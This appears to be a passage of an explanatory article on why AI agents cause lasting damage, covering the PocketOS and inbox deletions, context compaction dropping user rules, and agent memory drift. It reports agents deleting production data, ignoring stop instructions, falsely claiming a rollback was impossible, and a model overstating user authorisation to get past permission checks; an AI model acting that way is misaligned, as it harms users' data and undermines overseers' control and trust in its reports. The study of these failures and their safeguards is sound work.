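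The deletion belongs in R3 (hard to recover) in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme because PocketOS depended on another company's staff to reverse it. The recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. Anything the firms had entered over the weekend had gone into the three-month-old copy, so someone would also have had to merge it with Friday's data.

Railway says it has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through its API, but the scope of this change is a little unclear. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, an undated support thread from Subham, Railway's staff say the delay covers only deletions from the dashboard. Either the thread is older than the change or the change did not cover that customer's case.

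### What the agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. In a reply quoted in many headlines, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A model generates an explanation as it does any other text, from what is in its context, which by then included the deletion and the owner's question about it. A plausible account of carelessness was the obvious thing to write, whether or not it described what led to the tool call. The guess about staging may well be right, but neither company has published anything that would confirm it.

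Agents can also give wrong accounts of their own accidents. Vanlightly recounts how, in 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered his data.

The confession is more useful for the rule it quotes from the agent's instructions, which forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says that this matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules, and he counts it as a safeguard that failed. But a request to a cloud host's API is not a Git command, and the rule did not mention deleting a database, though any sensible reader would extend it to cover that. Clearer wording may not be enough. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the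 instruction, then ran more commands.

### Two later deletions

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described reports that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage. The claim that an agent deleted the season comes from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations could be true if a person gave the agent access it should not have had, but TV4's statement may also mean that no agent was responsible.

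The evidence for the 48,218 files is thinner still. It comes from one developer's post on Reddit, which has since disappeared.

If the reports are accurate, the agents in all three cases already had enough authority to delete the live copy of something valuable. At PocketOS and in the developer's project, the deletions took effect within seconds or minutes. PocketOS and the television producer had no recent backup that they could restore themselves. None of these deletions required the agent to misremember anything, unlike the deletion of a user's inbox in February 2026, which involved an instruction lost when the context was summarised.

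### How often agents take such actions

Incidents like these make the news because they are dramatic, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents take irreversible actions. The largest count comes from Anthropic, which had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so many of these actions were presumably intended. The share of available tools that can act irreversibly appears to be much higher, since about a fifth of those in Waghmare and Sufi's registry had a draft label of irreversible.

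Even a small share of irreversible calls can add up over a long run. If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But these calls must cluster in certain kinds of work, since an agent that answers customers makes many and one that edits code on a test machine may make none.

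Anthropic also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision was harder. Claude could not tell real work from tests, and counting individual calls gives extra weight to long coding runs.

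OpenAI measures unwanted actions directly by testing models in realistic workplace applications. The tests include ambiguous instructions and resources that are easy to confuse, but there is always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users.

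| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Only the top row resembles PocketOS, and its result is reassuring. But the other rows also describe lasting effects, and a leaked file or a settled payment can be harder to reverse than a deletion. Looking only at "destructive actions" misses most of the lasting changes in these tests.

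OpenAI gives percentages without the number of tasks behind them, which matters most for the rates of zero. If a model does something zero times in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 trials. The rows also can't all have the same denominator, because Sol's overall rate without the policy, 18.8%, is lower than its rate for unauthorised transactions. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so readers can infer little from the rates about ordinary use.

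Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes rare cases, found by monitoring Anthropic staff's use, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started further agents with permission checks switched off. Together with attempts to get round safety filters, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and all were aimed at finishing the user's task. This rate is compatible with the 64% and 19% that OpenAI measured, because OpenAI's test starts at a barrier, whereas Anthropic's rate is a share of all monitored completions, including those in which no barrier came up.

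### Where errors enter long runs

A deletion often results from a mistake made earlier in the run. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that contributed to the failure. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions. In those runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the final symptom appeared after a median of another 67% of the run.

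Of the 95 original errors, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 25 were fabrications, in which an agent asserted something it had never observed or gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real value, and some tools reported success anyway. The error usually began in the agent's plan or its beliefs about the task, and other agents then received it as fact.

In 68 runs, information contradicting the error appeared in the log before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

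These results show that failed runs often contained the information needed to prevent the failure. They don't show that agents ignore contrary evidence nine times out of ten, because the study looked only at failures. Runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected itself were more likely to succeed, and so to be left out of the sample.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents repeated the loop in a different form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would probably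 have repeated it.

Claude annotated the runs one at a time, and the study has no measure of agreement with human annotators on the full set of labels. The Who&When collection does include a human judgement of the decisive mistake in each run, and the step Claude labelled as the error's origin was within one step of that mistake in 52 of 88 cases. The study shows how an early error can survive to the end of a run. Its larger limitation here is that it doesn't show how often such an error then does damage that outlasts the run, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

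### Could a careless script have done the same?

Much of what went wrong at PocketOS could have gone wrong without an agent. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer wrote in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had mistakenly deleted the volume holding their production data. A Railway employee replied that the API's delete command was immediate and permanent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) recounts how Google deleted a $124 billion fund's cloud systems that year. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

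The objection is largely right about the size of the damage. A token with overly broad permissions, a deletion that takes effect immediately and a backup that is deleted with the original are dangerous whoever sends the command. Crane himself blames Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements, and writes that the story is not about "one bad agent". Most of the remedies, such as narrower credentials and separate backups, are also old.

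Agents do sometimes stop to ask for help, so Abdelwahab's account of how the damage starts is less convincing. Abdelwahab argues, too simply, that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access, which is what the PocketOS agent should have done. These averages don't predict what an agent will do on a particular occasion, however, and a single failure to stop was enough to cause the damage at PocketOS.

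An agent that looks for credentials when it gets stuck has, in effect, the combined permissions of every credential it can find, including ones its owner has forgotten. Crane's domain token was in a file where, as far as he knew, no program would use it to delete anything. With a fixed script, he could have checked this by reading the code.

A script's author chooses its actions before it runs, so a colleague can read the script and ask why it deletes a volume. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent planned its deletion only after the credential error, in the middle of a task unrelated to deleting data, so there was no deletion step to review before the task began.

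## How summarising the context removes standing instructions

When a long run fills the context window, most agents replace the older part with a summary, a step called context compaction. The summary usually preserves the goal but often omits instructions that limited how the agent could pursue it, such as "don't send anything until I've read it". The model may then act as if the user had never given those instructions, even though they still apply.

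### What happens when the context fills up

The software tracks the length of the history and compacts it at a set threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α*L*

where ℓ(*H*) is the number of tokens in the history *H*, *L* is the size of the context window, and α is a fraction that the designers choose. The UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a default of 0.9 in Inspect, its software for testing agents. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, OpenClaw normally starts at 75% of the window or sooner. Anthropic's service for developers uses a fixed number, which Anthropic's *Compaction* gives as 150,000 tokens by default.

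A model then writes the summary, usually the same one that is doing the task, though OpenClaw users can choose another. The summarising model may not see the whole history, because OpenClaw gives it at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the history is longer, half of the space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages, each trimmed to 2,000 characters. An instruction in the trimmed part of a long message is therefore lost before the summarising begins.

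Finally, the software replaces the old messages with the summary and the loop continues. Some text usually stays word for word. OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that does the same. Many systems also keep the system message, which holds the operator's instructions at the start of the context. Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk, but it summarises away rules it loaded only for a particular folder or type of file. Anthropic advises users to move rules into the main file if they must persist.

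The model no longer sees anything that compaction leaves out. OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk, so a person can still find a missing instruction there, but the model cannot follow it. The next compaction works from the previous summary, so a lost instruction does not normally return unless somebody repeats it.

### Why the goal survives and the rule does not

When Wang and colleagues compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. Summaries were a few hundred tokens long whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so the summary of the longer history had to cover ten times as much material in about the same space.

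What a summary keeps depends partly on what the designers ask for. In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the summary is there to provide continuity and asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, hypothesise that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs a constraint only to continue the task *correctly*. Their results are consistent with this. A goal also leaves traces in the work. An agent that forgets it was building a search page can look at the half-built page, but obeying an instruction not to touch the billing code leaves nothing to remind the agent of that instruction.

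Telling the summarising model to keep standing instructions helps only partly. Salle and colleagues' prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the summaries still lost many of them. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every standing constraint. In long chats, this raised the share of constraints that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summarising model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

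### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began trashing old mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, in which she asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing and tells it to stop three times by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, and Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on and shut it down there.

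Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The screenshot can't confirm her explanation, because it shows the agent's commands but not the summary. She wasn't sure it was the whole story. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed something.

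Losing the first instruction would not by itself explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because her messages telling it to stop were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* cites readers who said OpenClaw is hard-coded to halt on a plain "stop", but both of Yue's messages contained other words.

When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* gives the full exchange. Her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply, which taken literally contradicts her diagnosis, is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

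Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such a deletion. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they said so. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the context at 100,000. They continued each of 20 runs from its summary five times, using a different prompt each time, such as "Keep going". No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions that followed it.

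Agents deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. The sessions were not fully independent, because each group of five shared a summary, and the experiment used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The experiment makes Yue's diagnosis plausible but does not confirm it.

### Measuring violations before and after a summary

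In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested agents in nine settings. Each session began with a rule, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to someone outside the company, so counting violations did not depend on another model's judgement.

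Chen defines decay as the increase in violations due to compaction alone:

Δ = *v*(*M*, [*C*(*H*); *r*]) − *v*(*M*, [*H*; *r*])

Here *v* is the probability that model *M* breaks the rule, *H* is the history containing the rule, *C*(*H*) is the compacted history, and *r* is the final request. Both terms use the same model and request.

Chen ran seven models through the nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, 1,323 episodes in all. No model broke the rule while it was in their context, but after one summary the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen gave the models no rule at all, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so a single summary removed well over half of the rule's effect.

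For five of the models, another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. In some of these sessions, Chen deliberately tried to make the summary omit the rule, so the counts do not show how often summaries keep rules in ordinary use.

A follow-up test gives stronger evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, the model violated it in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate was 0%. The rate was also 0% when the model read an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of that history did not cause the violations, though many real histories are far longer.

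The kind of rule made a large difference. The table gives the rise in violations for each task, averaged over the seven models.

| Rule | Kind | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company rule | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company rule | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | Company rule | 43 |
| Buy nothing over $100 | Company rule | 43 |
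| Run database commands only in one region | Company rule | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | Safety norm | 14 |
| Do not read a secret login key | Safety norm | 10 |
| Do not reveal a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | Safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for company rules and 6 for safety norms. Models are often trained to refuse to reveal a social security number, even when the context doesn't forbid it, but their training doesn't cover a particular company's $100 cap on purchases. A safety test that covers only widely shared norms can therefore miss most of the effect.

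Chen also paired three models in every combination to test whether the violations came from the model that wrote the summary or the one that acted on it. Each figure below is the violation rate over 15 runs on the company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed to be the most reliable model, but that depended on its own summaries. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rules in 53% of runs. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This slightly overstates the result, because Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from the same DeepSeek summaries. But the choice of summariser clearly matters, and an operator who switches to a cheaper one may change how well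 the agent follows its rules without changing the agent's own model.

When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Text that an agent takes in from outside can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

Chen used tight word limits and ended every session with a request for the forbidden action, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of what happens in everyday work. A real user with a $100 limit may never ask for anything more expensive.

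### Long tasks and real sessions

Salle and colleagues studied much longer runs, using coding agents built on leading models from early 2026. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate a program from a working copy and its documentation. Three rules against cheating appear once, in the first message. The agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

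On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. The averages differed widely between models, at 0.51 missing rules for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model counted the missing rules, and one of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's results and mostly agreed with them. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher had not.

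The benchmark scores barely reflected this. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and scores hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers. A developer who judged compaction by task scores alone would see no problem with the two newer models, because the agent can reread its files to find out what it was building and finish the job about as well as before.

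Users give instructions as they work, and many of these exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

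Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate, averaging 17%. They inserted constraints such as "don't write my phone number into any file" near the start of histories of 100,000 tokens or more, covering chat, tool use and research. The average includes two crude methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and kept almost nothing. Results also varied widely. With the prompt that OpenClaw uses, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research sessions but 6.7% in long chats. The inserted constraints often had little to do with the surrounding conversation, which probably made them easier to lose than instructions a programmer gave about the task at hand. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 real constraints that Wang and colleagues took from software bug reports.

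The position of a rule also mattered. People tend to put their ground rules at the start, but in the tool-use sessions one model kept only 36% of constraints from the start of the history, compared with 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

A dropped rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it, and the evidence that this happens is weaker outside Chen's tests. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, agents broke a given rule before the next summary in 0.6% of cases when the last summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the last summary had kept it. In the programmers' sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 that it had kept. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping the rules caused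 the violations. With Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule did so before the first compaction.

These findings are compatible with Chen's. In Chen's tests, the agent was always asked to do what the rule forbade, so losing the rule mattered a great deal. Such requests may be rare in ordinary coding. It is well established that agents lose rules, but the damage this causes depends on the job. An agent with access to an inbox or a company's payments will probably have more chances to break a forgotten rule than one that works alone on a program.

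### Putting the rules back after each summary

Because a summary may omit the rules, software can store them in a separate buffer that it never summarises. Chen calls this constraint pinning. After every compaction, the software inserts the rules into the new context word for word and checks that they are still in force. The pinned text in Chen's tests was about 47 tokens long, which is negligible in a context of many thousands.

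Pinning the rules reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. It also did not make the agents overcautious. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

Chen describes two limits of pinning. It works only for rules that can be stated in a quotable sentence, so it doesn't protect an understanding that the user never put into words. It also doesn't settle who may change a rule. When a recent message falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel the pinned rule, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation could not override reduced this only to 10%. A model that receives everything as text has no reliable way to tell a real operator from an impostor, so Chen argues that changes to rules need a separate, trusted channel.

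Wang and colleagues used a small model to find the rules. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing constraint to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of constraints in the three settings. The researchers then asked a model to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that did not. With only the summary, it chose correctly about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so at least 93% of the time. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened.

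Existing products offer parts of this. In Chen's tests, violations did not increase when a rule was in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 points when the same rule was given as a user's instruction. Claude Code achieves a similar effect by reloading the main CLAUDE.md file, and Anthropic lets developers pause after a summary to insert their own instructions. All of these require someone to have put the rule in the right place beforehand, and Yue had typed hers into the chat.

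### Rules that do not depend on the text

A pinned rule is still only text, and the model may not follow it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction in the first message after the summary. Agents still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. One agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

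The deletion tool in that experiment ran whenever the agent called it. An approval gate on the tool would have prevented any agent from using it without permission, whatever the agent's summary contained. Yue's agent later wrote a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md to get approval before bulk operations. That should protect the rule from compaction, but a note in memory can't stop the agent from acting without approval.

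Chen's grading program caught violations by inspecting the details of tool calls, such as the recipient, the price or the region. If the same check had run before each call instead of afterwards, it would have blocked every violation it counted. Ordinary software could therefore have enforced the company rules that summaries lost so easily.

A program can compare a price with $100, but many instructions are harder to check. For example, a program can't easily tell whether an agent has understood a problem before starting to edit, or has kept to the spirit of "only small changes, please". In the programmers' sessions, instructions about how to work were among those most often lost in summaries. For many of these instructions, repeating the text is the only protection available.

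## How an agent's own memories change its behaviour

Long-term memory changes an agent's behaviour mostly by adding text to its context, whereas compaction does so by leaving text out. A note from an earlier job may be wrong, out of date or irrelevant to the current one. Outsiders can plant false notes, but an agent's ordinary work can be enough to change how it behaves.

### A loop in which outputs become inputs

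Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the change that an agent undergoes after a task as

θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

Here θ is the parts of the agent that can change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in the task the agent has just finished. The feedback *r* may be a customer's rating, a test result or the model's own assessment of its work. The function *f* is the procedure that uses θ, τ and *r* to produce an updated agent, θ′. In products such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, *f* mainly rewrites memory files and does not change the model's weights.

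An agent starts its next task with its updated memory, which influences what it does, and the record of what it does feeds into the next memory update. A wrong note can therefore lead to a wrong action, and unless feedback exposes the mistake, the record of that action joins the memory as another example to follow.

A simple invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong without memory. With memory, it retrieves one old record for each task, and if that record is wrong, it copies the mistake 80% of the time. If the agent stores every result, its long-run error rate *x* satisfies

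*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × *x*

which gives about 36%. If a check rejects nine out of ten wrong records before the agent stores them, the error rate stays near 11%. The model leaves out the benefit of copying correct records, which is the reason for giving an agent memory in the first place.

### Agents imitate the records they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. They call this tendency experience-following. They studied an agent that writes code to query hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 records in memory and then worked through at least 1,200 tasks under four rules for storing new results.

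| What the agent stores | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital agent that stored everything ended up with about 2,400 records and did worse than the one that kept its original 100. To check whether wrong records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old outputs with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When it had stored everything, or everything that a model approved, the gap grew during the run. They call this error propagation.

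The strictest rule worked best for all three agents, but it relied on an answer key as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. A working agent seldom has an answer key or such a reviewer. Deleting records that had led to poor results improved all three agents when the researchers used the answer key to judge those results, but made two of them worse when they used a language model.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The researchers also found experience-following in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were stronger at the time.

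### When lessons replace records

The agents in that study stored whole records of past tasks. In many newer systems, a model rewrites such records into general lessons, a step called memory consolidation. OpenClaw's "dreaming" job, for example, merges daily notes into MEMORY.md. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons stay useful when a model keeps revising them.

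Their clearest experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it write lessons from them. In one version, the model wrote lessons from all 19 solutions in a single pass. In the other, called streaming, it updated its lessons after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly.

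With single-pass lessons, GPT-5.4 still solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. With streamed lessons, it solved only 10 by the tenth round, although it had received the answers to all 19. The paper's abstract reports a 54% failure rate, but the detailed results show that the model solved about 54% of the puzzles and failed 47%.

The fall from 100% to 53% probably overstates the damage. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with single-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones. Single-pass accuracy was probably lower than before because a model that has solved a puzzle once won't solve it every time, so choosing puzzles it had just solved inflated its starting point.

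A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer measure. Without memory, GPT-5.4 had solved each of them in at least five of ten runs, with an average accuracy of 58.5%. Accuracy fell to 55.1% after one round of streamed lessons and to 38.5% after ten, which is still a large loss for a memory made entirely from correct solutions. After the tenth round, 13 of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs, which is very unlikely to be bad luck.

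Accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, so the length of the text did not cause the problem.

### Newer models improve and then decline

Zhang and colleagues also let newer models fully control their own memory, including inspecting, revising and deleting entries. Each model worked as a coding agent at its highest reasoning setting, and the researchers tested it on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 steps.

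| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved before they declined, so a developer who tested one after 50 steps might conclude that its memory was working well. By step 400, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher than it had without memory. GPT-5.5, the best of the four at these puzzles, gained only 2 points at its peak and finished 10 points below its starting score.

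Part of each decline may be due to chance, since one puzzle is worth two points and luck usually raises the highest of several noisy scores a little. Chance explains the 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability moves the peak but does not prevent the decline. This fits the four models they tested, but none of them is from the GPT-6 generation.

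### How a lesson goes wrong

Some bad lessons came from grouping the wrong experiences together. The stream contained six kinds of puzzle. When the model could keep raw examples for as long as it liked, it held examples of all six only after 71 steps and 568 examples. When the software required it to write lessons at every step, it often combined different kinds of puzzle in one lesson.

Other lessons omitted the conditions under which they were true. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lessons about moving an object to a new place misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. The Halden Paper summary had a similar flaw, because it kept the account number but left out "per email of 3 March".

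Lessons can also fit past examples too closely. When the model's examples came from only one family of puzzles, its lessons kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The study reproduces a set of ten lessons from a simulated science lab, including one that "the bathroom can be the final placement room". That may have been true of one earlier task, but it is little help with the next. The set also contains two pairs of word-for-word duplicates.

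Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it processed the same stream, to find out which part of the updating caused the damage. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. It solved 38.6% of them without any memory.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
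| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging part of the process, but its table doesn't establish this. Banning edits gained about 7 points, roughly the normal variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. The old lessons seem to have influenced how the model interpreted new evidence, even when it could not change them. However, hiding them is not a practical remedy, because a model that can't see its old lessons keeps adding duplicates. With larger updates, the duplicates eventually overran the context window.

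Updating less often is more practical. When the model updated only after every 32 examples, it reached 59.0%. It could compare more examples to find what they had in common, and it revised each lesson fewer times.

### The case for keeping raw records

Raw records did best in that comparison, and they also did well in simulations of everyday work. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with raw records of earlier tasks in its context. Three published systems that turned the same records into lessons reached 75%, 69% and 57%. Results were closer in AppWorld, a simulation of phone and computer apps, where lessons sometimes beat raw records. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that raw records are competitive, and recommend that developers compare any lesson-writing system with them.

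When the puzzle-solving agents could choose what to store, they filled the space for raw records and wrote few lessons. Agents that could not write lessons did about as well. This is a good reason to make consolidation optional and to keep the evidence behind each lesson. Keeping the original records also lets an owner check a suspicious lesson against them. At the bookkeeping firm, the original email would have shown that the "instruction" to pay the new account came from outside.

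Keeping raw records avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce, but it also preserves any mistakes the agent made. The puzzle records contained correct solutions, whereas the hospital agent stored its own errors and got worse. Records also keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary. For now, an agent can keep its raw records and use a summary as a guide to them.

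Telling the model to be sceptical of its stored lessons recovers part of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used software to search for a better prompt for an agent with damaged lessons. The best prompt it found told the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint, and accuracy rose from 48% to 66%. Because the agent improved by relying less on its memory, it is unclear what the lessons were contributing.

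### How routine work can weaken caution

A memory can help an agent finish its work and still make it less safe. Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for self-improvement by an agent that goes wrong in unintended and harmful ways. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced code that met the test's definition of success.

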